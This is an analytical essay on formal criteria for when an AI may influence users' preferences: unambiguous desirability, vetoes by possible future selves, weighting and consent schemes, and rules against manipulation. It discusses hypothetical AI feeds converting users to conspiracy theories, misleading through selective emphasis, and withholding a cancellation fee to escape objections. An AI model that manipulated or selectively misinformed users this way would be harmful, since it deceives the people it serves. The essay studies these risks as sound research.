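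Carroll and colleagues say little about computation. They expect standard techniques to handle most of the objectives they compare, but list ParetoUD among the two that may be hardest to optimise. They also think it is probably too conservative for anyone to want in practice. Their concern about optimisation seems right for a chatbot with a large and uncertain list of possible users, but too pessimistic for a small, known problem, where the linear programme finds an answer directly. Knowing the selves and their scores remains difficult.

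### Learning an acceptable policy from data

A hospital or company faces a closely related problem when it has records of its current policy and wants a better one that does no worse on any of several objectives. This requirement is UD if each objective is a self's total and the current policy is inaction.

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, maximise a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights chosen by the user, while requiring a high probability that no objective does noticeably worse than under the current policy. The method allows only small departures from that policy where data are scarce. It also checks every objective in every state. This is stricter than UD because a self's gains in one situation cannot make up for its losses in another.

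They tested it on the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The two objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that doctors had rarely given to patients in the same condition.

| Policy | Estimated survival score (higher is better) | Penalty for rare treatments (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weight on survival only, no constraints | 97.7 | 27.6 |
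| Weight on survival only, constrained | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, constrained | 86.8 | 2.5 |

Maximising survival without constraints doubled the penalty for rare treatments. The survival estimate of 97.7 is also suspect, since it relies on treatments with little evidence. The constraints kept the penalty from doubling, but the third policy is worse than the fourth on both objectives, including the only one it was meant to maximise. By these estimates, it is far from Pareto efficient. Satija and colleagues do not claim that their policies are optimal, and the comparison shows why a guarantee of no harm cannot replace the search for a better policy.

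The work their method requires grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so it is manageable for two selves but not for a million. Other papers in this line of research, including *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), aim to improve on the current policy for a single reward function.

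In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) return to the case of several objectives and try to prevent a harmful policy from passing by luck when many are tested. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing a policy with one part of the data and testing it with the rest. The method in *SNPL* adds noise to the choice so that the choice depends only weakly on any one person's record, which allows all the data to be used for both steps. Applied to a technology company's text messages, the method found acceptable policies up to four times as often as other methods.

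But Cho and colleagues assume that the AI's earlier actions don't affect the people it meets later. This assumption is reasonable for a single text message, but it excludes the influence that a DR-MDP is meant to describe.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does cover decisions over many steps. To avoid violating any constraint, it mixes each candidate policy with a policy already known to be safe. Inaction, the obvious safe policy for UD, cannot be used this way. If a candidate leaves natural Bob one point worse off than inaction does, an even mixture of the two still leaves him half a point worse off, and only pure inaction brings the loss to zero.

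The safe policy has to be one that every self strictly prefers to inaction. Giving bus times for three steps gains natural Bob 30, so using that policy in place of the candidate about 3% of the time would offset his loss. The method doesn't work without such a policy, and in some problems none exists.

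## When the constraints leave nothing but inaction

Bob's AI can look up bus times because both of his selves want them. Few of Carroll and colleagues' examples include that kind of help. They list the best policy for five small DR-MDPs under each objective they compare. Inaction is the best policy in all five under constrained real-time reward, and in four under ParetoUD.

| Example | Constrained real-time reward | ParetoUD | The researchers' label for inaction |
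|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the conspiracy theories | Do nothing | Do nothing | Desirable |
| Derek and poetry | Do nothing | Do nothing | Desirable |
| Clickbait | Show ordinary news | Show ordinary news | Desirable |
| Diana and the personal trainer | Do nothing | Do nothing | Roughly desirable |
| Charlie and dehydration | Do nothing | Raise his target to three | Roughly desirable |

Ordinary news counts as inaction in the clickbait example. The one exception is Charlie, whom ParetoUD lets the AI make anxious.

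These counts are weak evidence of how often the constraints would block a real system. Carroll and colleagues built the examples to prove that each objective can fail, and most of them feature an AI with an incentive to influence someone badly, so inaction looks good, as the last column shows. Their table also leaves out Taylor, who is stuck between two careers and whom ParetoUD does help. Adding Taylor would change ParetoUD's count from four out of five to four out of six.

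The constraints are clearly more cautious than five of the other objectives on the same set of problems. These five rely, respectively, on the judgment of the present self, the final self, the initial self, the selves that inaction would have produced, and the present self with no regard for later steps. From the starting points in the examples, each leads to constant inaction in two cases out of five, though not always the same two.

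### One objector is enough

If some reachable self, φ, ranks inaction strictly above every other policy, then unambiguous desirability (UD) permits only inaction. This explains most of the ParetoUD column.

The proof takes one step. UD requires EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable self θ. But EU_φ(π) < EU_φ(π_noop) for every policy π other than inaction, so every such policy fails. (Two policies count as the same here if they differ only in situations that never arise.)

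Natural Bob is such a self when the AI's only options are conspiracy theories and silence, because every theory lowers his total.

UD can also leave only inaction even when no self ranks inaction first. For example, Alice's assistant could book a running course or a painting course. When each self rated its own course at 3 and the other at −1, both accepted a coin toss. Suppose instead that each rates the other course at −5.

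If the assistant books running with probability p and painting otherwise, the runner gains 3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5 and the painter gains 3 − 8p. The runner accepts only if p is at least 5/8 and the painter only if p is at most 3/8, so no p satisfies both. Adding some chance of booking nothing doesn't help, because the two gains still add up to −2 times the chance of booking a course, which means at least one self loses. So the assistant books nothing, although each self would prefer one of the courses to nothing.

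### A test for help that everyone wants

Adding the two gains is a special case of a general test, which multiplies each self's gain over inaction by a weight and adds the results. The weights must be zero or more, with at least one above zero. If the number of selves is finite and the AI may randomise, a policy that every self strictly prefers to inaction exists exactly when no such weighting makes inaction optimal.

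As before, Δ_θ(π) is self θ's gain from π over inaction. One direction is easy to prove. If every self gains from π, every weighted sum of the gains is positive. Inaction's weighted sum is always zero, so inaction isn't optimal under any weighting.

The proof of the other direction is geometric. Each policy's gains can be represented as a point with one coordinate per self, with inaction at the origin. The AI can choose between two policies at random before it starts, so every point on the line segment between their two points is also available. The set of available points is therefore convex.

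Suppose no policy helps every self. Then this set never meets the region where every coordinate is positive, which is also convex. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can divide two convex sets that don't meet. So there are weights w_θ, not all zero, and a number c such that

Σ_θ w_θ Δ_θ(π) ≤ c ≤ Σ_θ w_θ x_θ

for every policy π and every point x whose coordinates are all positive.

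Inaction's gains are zero, so c is at least 0. The coordinates of x can be as close to zero as we like, so c is also at most 0 and must equal 0. If a self's weight were negative, a very large x_θ for that self would push the right-hand sum below zero, so no weight is negative. The left-hand inequality then implies that no policy has a weighted sum above zero, so inaction is optimal for these weights.

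*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general result behind this test. Weighted sums can find every Pareto optimal policy if the AI may randomise, but can miss some otherwise. Alice's original scores show why the test needs randomisation. Neither running nor painting on its own helps both selves. Yet if the runner has weight v and the painter 1 − v, running scores 4v − 1 and painting scores 3 − 4v. These add up to 2, so at least one is always 1 or more, and no weighting makes inaction optimal.

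For Bob, each step of influence costs his natural self 110 and gains his influenced self 200. With weight w on natural Bob and 1 − w on influenced Bob, a step of influence adds

200(1 − w) − 110w = 200 − 310w

With equal weights, influence scores 45 points a step more than inaction. But inaction is optimal once natural Bob has at least 20/31 of the weight, or about 65%. One such weighting is enough to prove that no policy helps both Bobs.

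With bus times included, inaction is never optimal. Each lookup is worth 10 to natural Bob and 120 to influenced Bob, so its weighted gain is positive whatever the weights. The theorem therefore guarantees a policy that both prefer to inaction.

UD also permits policies that leave some selves indifferent, which the test as stated doesn't cover. But suppose inaction is optimal for a weighting that gives every self positive weight. The weighted sum of the gains from any policy then can't be positive, so if no self loses, every gain must be zero. UD therefore permits only inaction and policies that every self considers exactly as good. In Bob's case without the bus times, a weight of 70% on natural Bob is enough to show this.

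The weights can also help a designer identify which selves are blocking the AI. Linear programming software normally calculates them while searching for the largest minimum gain. If all the weight can go on one self, that self ranks no option above inaction. With Alice's revised scores, the runner's weight must lie between 3/8 and 5/8, so the obstacle is the conflict between her selves, and neither could block the assistant alone.

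### How vetoes accumulate

Each additional self can only remove policies from the acceptable set or leave it unchanged. Political scientists see the same pattern in governments, where more veto players generally mean less scope for changing policy. George Tsebelis used the term "veto player" for any person or body that must agree to a change in the status quo, such as a president, a parliamentary chamber or a party in a coalition.

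Change is also harder when the veto players want very different things, and adding one whose views lie between those of the existing players may not make it any harder.

An artificial example can illustrate the effect of the number of selves, though it is not an estimate for any real assistant. Suppose an AI can depart from its default in three independent ways, each of which can go in either direction. Each self has a favourite direction in this three-dimensional space and gains from any small change within 90 degrees of it. Some change then helps every self if all the favourite directions lie on the same side of some plane through the default.

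J. G. Wendel published a formula for this probability in 1962, and Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, explain and extend it. For N selves and d independent ways to deviate, the chance is

[ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ] / 2^(N−1)

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. With six selves and three dials, this is (1 + 5 + 10)/32, or 50%.

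| Selves | Chance that some change helps all of them | Average share of directions that help all, if any does | Chance if each dial can only turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 3.1% | 14% |
| 10 | 9% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.26% | 0.006% |

The third column comes from another result in Cover and Efron. Even when acceptable directions exist, they fall within a fairly small range, which the designer has to find.

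The last column corrects for an awkward feature of inaction. An AI that does nothing can send more messages but not fewer, so it often sits at the end of the dial. If all three dials can only turn up, the three limits act like three more selves with vetoes. (This calculation also assumes that reversing what any dial does to everyone would leave the probabilities unchanged.)

Wendel's formula assumes that the selves' favourite directions are independent and come from a continuous distribution in which any direction is as likely as its opposite. The illustration also assumes that gains add up across the three dials, which is reasonable only for small changes.

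One person's selves are unlikely to be so unrelated. If all 20 want accurate answers, for example, a change that improves accuracy helps all 20. The symmetry assumption is also pessimistic. No direction helps everyone when the points surround the origin, and Wagner and Welzl (2001) found that independent random points from a continuous distribution are most likely to do this when the distribution is symmetric. So for independent selves drawn from any other continuous distribution, the chance of finding help that everyone wants is at least as high as in the second column.

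Still, it may not be high enough. Suppose there is one dial and each self independently has a 90% chance of wanting it turned up. The chance that all of them want this is 35% for ten selves, 12% for 20, and only 0.003% for 100. The result can be even worse if the selves aren't independent. If two selves rate every action in exactly opposite ways, the only options left are inaction and actions that both rate the same as inaction.

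Vetoes have a recognised drawback in politics as well. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes a perceived conflict between sustaining good policies and changing them when circumstances require it. Fewer veto players are generally thought to make such changes easier. The same vetoes that stop an assistant from steering Alice towards fast food could stop it from helping her adjust to a new illness.

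### Why a more capable AI may be allowed to do less

Under UD, every self the AI could produce has a veto, so the list of veto players depends partly on what the AI can do. In a government, the constitution usually determines who the veto players are.

Suppose Bob's AI gains the ability to frighten him so badly that he becomes a recluse who rates silence at 0 and every message at −1. The AI does not intend to do this. But recluse Bob is now reachable, and he ranks inaction above everything else, so the AI is no longer allowed to look up the bus times. If the developer removes the ability, recluse Bob loses his veto and the AI is allowed to help again.

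Constrained real-time reward doesn't have this problem. Giving the AI a new action doesn't change the person's natural evolution, so every policy that met the constraint before still meets it, and the AI may gain others.

Planning further ahead has a similar effect to a new ability. As Carroll and colleagues note, an AI with a horizon of ten steps can't carry out influence that takes a hundred, and lengthening the horizon leaves all the shorter routes available. A chatbot that plans over a year may therefore have to satisfy selves that no single conversation could produce.

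More capable AIs also have more ways to help, so the balance depends on whether those or the number of selves grows faster. In Wendel's formula, the chance is 50% whenever there are twice as many selves as independent ways to deviate (dials), so it is the same for six selves and three dials as for twelve selves and six dials. But the number of selves can grow much faster. An AI that can switch three yes-or-no traits can reach eight selves, while four traits give 16 and five give 32.

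If each trait also comes with one new dial, the chance that some change helps everyone is 23% with three traits, 1.8% with four and 0.002% with five. Selves that share traits would probably agree more often than this, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

In an extreme version of this problem, an AI could be in any of a very broad class of computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that every policy is then Pareto optimal across those environments. For any policy and rival, one can construct a "buddy environment" that, once the two act differently, gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever.

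A list of selves could be equally varied, so that each policy is some self's favorite. One self would then prefer inaction to everything else and veto every other policy.

### Diana's trainer

The constraints are harder to accept because they can't be relied on to block mainly harmful influence. The case of Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her off the couch, shows why. Her scores match Bob's exactly, with tired Diana in the place of natural Bob and energised Diana in the place of influenced Bob.

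Tired Diana therefore vetoes every nudge under UD, just as natural Bob vetoes every conspiracy theory. Constrained real-time reward forbids nudges because Diana would have stayed tired without them. (As in the table, this counts the change that the AI's last action causes.) Changing either constraint's formula to loosen it for Diana loosens it equally for Bob.

Not everyone will agree that the trainer should nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues call leaving her alone roughly desirable and nudging her hard to assess. She may be right that she needs the rest, and an AI that keeps overruling her would be paternalistic.

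But her objection can be weaker than natural Bob's. If tired Diana rated a nudge at 9 and inaction at 10, she would veto the nudge even if energised Diana rated it at 1,000. UD doesn't factor in how much each self cares, which protects Bob from a fanatical future self but also lets brief, mild reluctance block a large benefit.

The result does depend on what tired Diana thinks of the consequences. Suppose she gives 10 points to a day without a nudge and 0 to a day with one, but adds one point to each later day on which she is fitter. If one nudge keeps her fitter for good, she prefers it when more than ten later days count. UD then allows the nudge if energised Diana agrees. Constrained real-time reward still forbids it, because the nudge changes who she becomes.

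Much ordinary help with self-control may be like this. People who hate their alarm clock at seven are often glad the night before that it will ring. UD permits this kind of help if the reluctant self would accept it knowing the results. It blocks the help if that self doesn't want the results either, as could easily be the case for a teenager who sees no point in mathematics.

### Is inaction a safe default?

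Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, its developers may need to ask whether they should build it at all. That seems right for a feed that can only show Bob conspiracy theories or nothing.

This conclusion is harder to draw about a broader system, because one careless survey response or one strange reachable self can produce the same result as a thoroughly harmful design. If UD left only inaction for every harmful system and for 95% of worthwhile ones, a developer who began with even odds that a system was harmful would be only 51% sure after seeing this result. The result would be more informative if the developer could show that UD leaves many worthwhile systems with options other than inaction.

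Kanwal and Tran are more critical, arguing that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real settings and so makes alignment trivial. They base this partly on the claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, but Taylor's case shows that the claim holds only for UD. Their prediction about real settings may well be right anyway, because real people have many possible selves and any one of them can object.

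Doing nothing can also leave people badly off. If Diana stays on the couch for years, UD counts no harm to her, because it uses that outcome as the baseline for measuring harm. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately shape children's values, and that health services try to change people's desire to smoke or use drugs. Bioethicists also distinguish autonomous preferences from those that come from coercion or illness. UD doesn't make this distinction, so a smoker could, during a craving, veto a programme they want at every other time.

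Choosing inaction as the reference point is a value judgement, and in Diana's case the choice of reference point determines which policy the trainer must follow. Suppose her trainer already nudges her every day, and the designer treats this routine as the default. Energised Diana ranks constant nudging above every other policy, so by the first result she vetoes any reduction. The trainer must then nudge her at every step, against tired Diana's wishes.

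Likewise, if Bob's default is a feed that always shows him conspiracy theories, the Bob it has influenced can veto every attempt to remove them. A unanimity requirement protects whatever the designer chooses as the status quo, so it requires a separate argument that the status quo deserves protection.

There are reasonable arguments for choosing silence. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, and a company is more clearly responsible for what its AI does to Bob than for what his friends do to him. Diana can also get encouragement from a friend or a gym if her AI stays quiet, while someone manipulated by an AI may never realise they need help. This last argument is weaker for a person who has nobody else to ask.

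Showing people nothing also affects them. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. So users' politics and moods could depend a good deal on whether "doing nothing" means an unranked feed or no feed at all.

How cautious an AI should be depends on how its designer weighs the two kinds of mistake. Suppose the AI can't tell cases like Diana's from cases like Bob's, and must influence either everyone or no one. If one wrongful conversion is as bad as ten missed opportunities to help, leaving everyone alone is better unless more than 10 in 11 cases (about 91%) resemble Diana's. An exercise app might meet that standard, while a general chatbot might not. But choosing the ten-to-one ratio requires the kind of moral judgement that UD was meant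 to avoid.

Carroll and colleagues describe a difficult trade-off for designers, who can either add value only where it is unambiguous and risk favouring inaction, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk choosing wrongly. They are cautiously optimistic because people already help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. They also note that societies cope with impossibility results in other areas, such as combining different people's preferences.

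This is a strong reason to doubt that acceptable help requires every self's approval. A teacher who needed the consent of every version of a pupil could hardly teach, and most people don't conclude that teaching is wrong. It is less clear whether an AI could do without this requirement, because human helpers have limits that an AI may lack. A friend who talks Diana into going for a run can turn her into only a few different people, can influence perhaps a dozen others, and will probably find out if she regrets going.

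## Loosening the constraints and what each concession costs

Unambiguous desirability (UD) gives a veto to every self the person could become. If this leaves an assistant no permissible action, its designer could deny some selves a veto, ignore small losses, let one self's gains outweigh another's losses, or ask the person to agree to a change beforehand. The designer could also stop judging the resulting values and restrict only how the assistant may change them.

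Diana's trainer and Bob's conspiracy feed are a useful test of each proposal because many people would allow the trainer but not the feed. The scores in the two cases are identical. Each step of influence loses 110 points for tired Diana or natural Bob and gains 200 for energised Diana or influenced Bob. To allow only the trainer, the designer therefore has to add information that the scores leave out.

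### Giving fewer selves a veto

UD could count only the selves that might occur if the AI did nothing. Recluse Bob, whom the AI could create by frightening him, would then lose his veto over the bus times, and new abilities would no longer reduce what the AI may do. (But even a one-in-a-million natural chance of becoming a recluse would restore the full veto.)

This rule still doesn't let Diana's trainer nudge her, because she would stay tired if the trainer did nothing, and her tired self rejects every nudge. It also removes the vetoes of selves with good reason to object. The Derek who hates being a poet exists only if the AI pushes him into poetry, so he gets no veto and the AI may push him.

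Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a harder case. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards above the level of the book, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. UD forbids an AI to help her, because the Cheragh with higher standards objects. If only natural selves count, the AI may help, and it is hard to see her as a victim of that help.

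A narrower change is to count only the selves that could occur under either the proposed policy or inaction. The unhappy poet gets his veto back, while recluse Bob still has none as long as looking up bus times never frightens anyone. But this rule gives the assistant a reason to withhold information. Suppose Alice's assistant could enrol her in a gym with a large cancellation fee. She would approve if she didn't know about the fee and object if she did. Under UD, the Alice who knows has a veto because the assistant could tell her, but under the narrower rule the assistant can avoid that veto by not mentioning the fee.

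One response is to count only informed selves. A demanding version of this standard is philosophers' ideal observer, who knows everything relevant and judges it calmly and impartially. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can put a real person in that condition to collect their ratings. A designer could estimate the ratings instead, but adding an ideal self to the existing list would only add another veto. The ideal self would have to replace the ordinary ones, and the result would then depend on the estimated ratings.

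A milder filter removes the veto of any self whose ratings rest on false beliefs. Influenced Bob loses his veto, and natural Bob still blocks the conspiracy theories. If Bob has already become a permanent believer, though, no self has a veto and every policy passes, so the designer needs a separate rule for that case.

The filter doesn't clearly help Diana, because she may know all about the benefits of exercise and still want to stay on the couch. The designer can remove her veto only by treating tiredness as a defect in her judgement, when it might be a good reason to rest.

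People could instead choose which of their selves hold a veto. Diana might disown the self who scrolls on the couch, and Bob would presumably disown the conspiracy theorist. Only energised Diana and natural Bob would then hold vetoes, which would allow the trainer's influence but not the feed's. But influenced Bob would disown natural Bob, and tired Diana might disown her energised self. If the initial self makes the choice, a Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist can permanently remove natural Bob's veto.

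Kanwal and Tran's "reflective endorsement" constraint uses the final self's judgment, limiting how dissatisfied the person may be at the end compared with some readily available alternative. Suppose we measure dissatisfaction as the points lost relative to the best alternative, and allow none. Over three steps, constant conspiracy theories leave an influenced Bob and constant silence leaves a natural Bob, and neither would change anything. One theory followed by two steps of silence fails because it leaves a natural Bob 110 points short of the best alternative. Constant theories and constant silence are the only fixed sequences that pass, so the constraint, used alone, allows influence that lasts but forbids influence that wears off.

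Kanwal and Tran also limit conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. This may distinguish tired Diana, who probably values fitness, from natural Bob, who feels no such conflict. They want the AI to adjust a person's goals to support deeper commitments. But their formula measures only disagreement, so the trainer could also satisfy it by persuading Diana to stop caring about fitness. Alice's assistant did much the same when it soothed her guilt about fast food.

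### Small losses and outvoted selves

A designer can keep every self on the list but ignore losses up to some amount δ:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) − δ for every reachable self θ

This helps with trivial objections. If δ is 3, the imaginary Bob who rates every word from the AI at −1 and silence at 0 can no longer stop it from giving him bus times for three steps. If tired Diana rates a nudge at 9 and rest at 10, an allowance of one point per step lets her trainer nudge her. With her original scores, a total allowance of 11 points lets the trainer nudge her once with a probability of 10%. The same allowance also lets the conspiracy feed show Bob one theory with a probability of 10%.

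The allowance removes one of UD's main advantages, which is that each self can use its own scale. If natural Bob multiplies all his scores by ten, the same δ permits a tenth as much influence, so he again has a reason to exaggerate.

To avoid this, the designer could set the allowance as a share of the gap between each self's best and worst policies. Natural Bob's scores run from −100 to 10 per step, so a 5% allowance permits conspiracy theories at 5% of steps, whatever scale he uses. But if tired Diana's scores run only from 9 to 10, her trainer may also nudge her at just 5% of steps, because the rule no longer adjusts for how mild her reluctance is.

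It also depends on actions the AI would never take. Suppose the feed could publish Bob's medical records, which natural Bob rates at −2,190 per step. The gap grows to 2,200 points, and 5% of that is 110, exactly the number of points he loses from a step of conspiracy theories. The feed is then allowed to show him conspiracy theories at every step.

Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity has a much bigger effect. If each of 20 selves independently has a 90% chance of wanting a change, requiring 16 of them instead of all 20 raises the chance of approval from 12% to about 96%. If there are 100 selves and 80 must agree, the chance of approval is 99.9%.

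The result depends on how the designer counts Bob's selves. Suppose the model has one natural Bob but a separate influenced Bob for each of 19 conspiracy theories he might believe. Then 95% of Bob's selves want to see conspiracy theories. Under unanimity, splitting one self into several that agree doesn't change the result.

The designer could weight each self by how long it lasts. But how long a self lasts depends on the AI's policy, so an AI that converts Bob early gives the converted Bob most of the weight. If the designer instead uses how long each self would last if the AI did nothing, all the weight goes to natural Bob in his case and to tired Diana in hers.

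### Weighing the selves

In his work on nudges, Pettigrew has each self average the scores of all the selves in a given life. This comes from his broader theory of how to make decisions when your values may change. In his short version of that theory, given in Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a person is a collective of past, present and future selves, and the present self makes decisions for all of them. It must take future selves' values into account but may give its own a bit more weight. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

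A project summary from the University of Bristol compares this to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels, where weighted averages are the most popular method. The comparison only partly supports the method, because the scientists are estimating the same quantity and their errors can cancel out, while natural Bob and influenced Bob may want different things.

For Bob and Diana, the result of a weighted average depends on which selves judge each life. Suppose the natural or tired self has weight w and the other self has weight 1 − w. If only the selves who live a life judge it, as in Pettigrew's test for nudges, constant influence scores 100 − 200w per step and inaction scores 10, so inaction wins when w is above 45%. If both selves judge both lives, influenced Bob's hatred of silence counts even if he never exists, and inaction wins only when w is above about 65%.

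| Weight on natural Bob or tired Diana | Only the selves in a life judge it | Both selves judge both lives |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Influence | Influence |
| 55% | Inaction | Influence |
| 70% | Inaction | Inaction |

Giving the present self slightly more than half the weight therefore protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch under the first method. Under the second, it gets Diana off the couch but leaves Bob unprotected. To treat them differently, the designer has to give natural Bob more weight than tired Diana, which means deciding the cases in advance.

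The first method also depends on what counts as one self. If each moment of Bob's life has equal weight, natural Bob gets half the weight with two steps of influence but only a third with three. Inaction is then the better choice with two steps, and influence is better with three or more, just as under real-time reward.

Duties to past selves don't help much once the conversion is permanent. Natural Bob is then a past self in every life still open to Bob, so that self needs about 65% of the weight to stop the theories. It can't have that much if the present self gets more than half.

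L. A. Paul questions how anyone could know the scores. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, can't be fully imagined beforehand. Pettigrew suggests that prospective parents can still estimate how much they would value parenthood by asking other parents. In his simplified example, 10% of parents value it at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. The average is −0.8, although 70% of parents value it positively.

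Paul replies that someone who decides this way is alienated from the decision, because he gives up his own perspective and faces "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew answers that the statistics are evidence about what that person will value, so using them is different from adopting society's moral views for lack of one's own. That seems right when the person makes the decision himself, but it is less convincing when an AI uses the same statistics to steer him, because he may never see the estimate or get a chance to reject it.

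The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a different objection, which may matter more for AI. Pettigrew belongs to many groups, including all parents, adoptive parents, gay parents and parents with similar support from friends. Statistics for one group don't show that the others are the same, so Moss denies that an estimate based on them gives him knowledge or a reason to act. Suppose that in a narrower group 20% value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 20% at −12. The average is then 1.4, so if a childless life is worth 0, the advice reverses and favours parenthood.

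Some theories of decision-making allow an option if it is best on at least one reasonable estimate, so an AI could choose whichever group supports what it was going to do anyway. Stricter theories require the option to be best on every reasonable estimate, which gives each group something like a veto and often leaves the AI doing nothing again.

### Agreeing to a change in advance

People who take up tutoring or therapy usually know that it may change them. A designer could let one self consent to a particular kind of change for a fixed period, during which later selves could not veto it. For example, energised Diana could ask her trainer on Sunday to nudge her all week. Natural Bob would never give the conspiracy feed such permission.

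This separates the two cases only if the AI asks the right self. Diana refuses if she is tired when the trainer first asks her. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the feed first asks him, he could tell it to show him more theories whenever he starts to doubt them.

Consent is also harder to defend when someone else, or a later self, bears the loss. Pettigrew describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to charity after he retires. He likes the idea now, but the decision is irreversible, and he expects that by then he would rather give the money to his children. UD gives the older Fernando a veto, while advance consent lets the younger one give away part of the older one's income.

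Most of the difficulty arises when a person wants to withdraw from an agreement. Suppose Diana agrees to a week of nudges from an AI trainer, then gets tired and tells it to stop. If the trainer obeys at once, the agreement achieves nothing, since it was meant for exactly these moments, but if it never obeys, she has an AI that ignores her.

A waiting period is a compromise that gives the trainer time to nudge the user again before her withdrawal of consent takes effect. If the nudge leaves her energised, she cancels the withdrawal. The same rule would trap Bob if he had agreed to be shown conspiracy theories while he believed in them. Natural Bob would tell the feed to stop, but it could show him one more theory during the waiting period, and influenced Bob would then tell it to continue.

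The designer could suspend all influence during the waiting period. Natural Bob would then confirm his withdrawal and escape. But tired Diana would also confirm hers, so her training would end on the first evening she didn't feel like training.

Consent may work better if people can say directly how they want their preferences to change. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. He knows that time with his friend Gail would have this effect. He still thinks joking is a waste of time, so he might rate an evening with her at −2 and an evening of reading at 0. UD then forbids an AI to arrange the visit. If he could also give 5 points to this change in his values, the visit would score 3 and he would approve.

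But after the visit, the new Giang may want to become slightly more frivolous. If each version of him welcomes one more small change, the AI can continue until he takes nothing seriously, which the original Giang would have hated. So he has to limit the total change when he first agrees. The AI must also be unable to earn his approval by changing what he wants to want, a problem Ashton and Franklin acknowledged for recommender systems.

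Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor could be compared with a human tutor instead of with minimal intervention. It could then change its pupils about as much as a human tutor would, without asking them to approve each change. Similarly, Diana's AI may nudge her if it is compared with a human trainer. The result for Bob depends on whether the designer compares the feed with a librarian or a recruiter.

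The formula compares only the average preferences under the two policies. If a human tutor would leave a pupil's interest in mathematics unchanged, an AI that gave the pupil an even chance of coming to love or hate the subject could still match that average. To rule this out, a designer has to compare the whole distribution of preferences under each policy.

### Restricting the means

The remaining option is to let people's values change in any direction, provided the AI is honest, doesn't hide its influence and doesn't exploit weaknesses. This rule can distinguish between two actions that have the same scores. The feed breaks it by converting Bob with fabricated evidence, but the trainer can openly remind Diana that she wanted to exercise.

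AI companies already have rules of this kind. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, prohibit a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It permits appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant.

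The rule against selective emphasis is necessary because an AI can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose 20 independent facts bear on whether a town council covered up a chemical leak. Ten double the odds of a cover-up and ten halve them. Bob starts with even odds and would still have even odds after hearing all 20, but if he hears only the ten incriminating facts and doesn't realise that the AI selected them, he ends with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of a cover-up.

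To enforce the rule, somebody has to decide what a fair selection would be. Kanwal and Tran propose constraining the person's beliefs instead of the AI's statements. For every belief that affects someone's preferences, the expected factual error must not increase from one step to the next. This constraint detects the problem with the ten selected facts if the developer knows how much confidence the full evidence supports. It also distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's without requiring anyone to decide which self is the real one, as long as the theories are false and the nudges leave Diana's beliefs as accurate as before.

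The constraint applies only to factual errors, not moral disagreements, so an AI could still change someone's values a great deal. Because it limits expected error, it also allows a message with a small chance of badly misleading Bob if the message is likely enough to correct him.

Disclosure does not reliably protect people from influence. Teng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after a warning about the bias.

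Values can also shift when the AI isn't trying to persuade anyone. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked for at most ten minutes to an AI "thinking partner" that named no values and argued for no position. Their reported priorities shifted towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the study's scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), compared with those of people who saw non-interactive AI material. This shift is about as large as the effect in experiments that deliberately target values.

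The shift had receded by the next task, so it provides little evidence about lasting change. But a temporary shift can still affect a decision someone makes during the conversation, such as whether to take a job abroad or stay near elderly parents. No rule about honesty or manipulation would obviously forbid such a conversation.

Developers also have trouble checking whether their models influence people acceptably. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI distorted users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for such distortion, though the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with potential for distortion.

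The instructions for classifying the conversations show how hard it is to avoid judging outcomes. Under them, some changes in values are appropriate, but a change is a distortion if users "do not endorse" it or if it "conflicts with their authentic values". Influenced Bob endorses his conversion, so it counts as a distortion only if it conflicts with his authentic values. A single transcript may contain little evidence of what those values are, so rates measured this way could miss the most successful influence.

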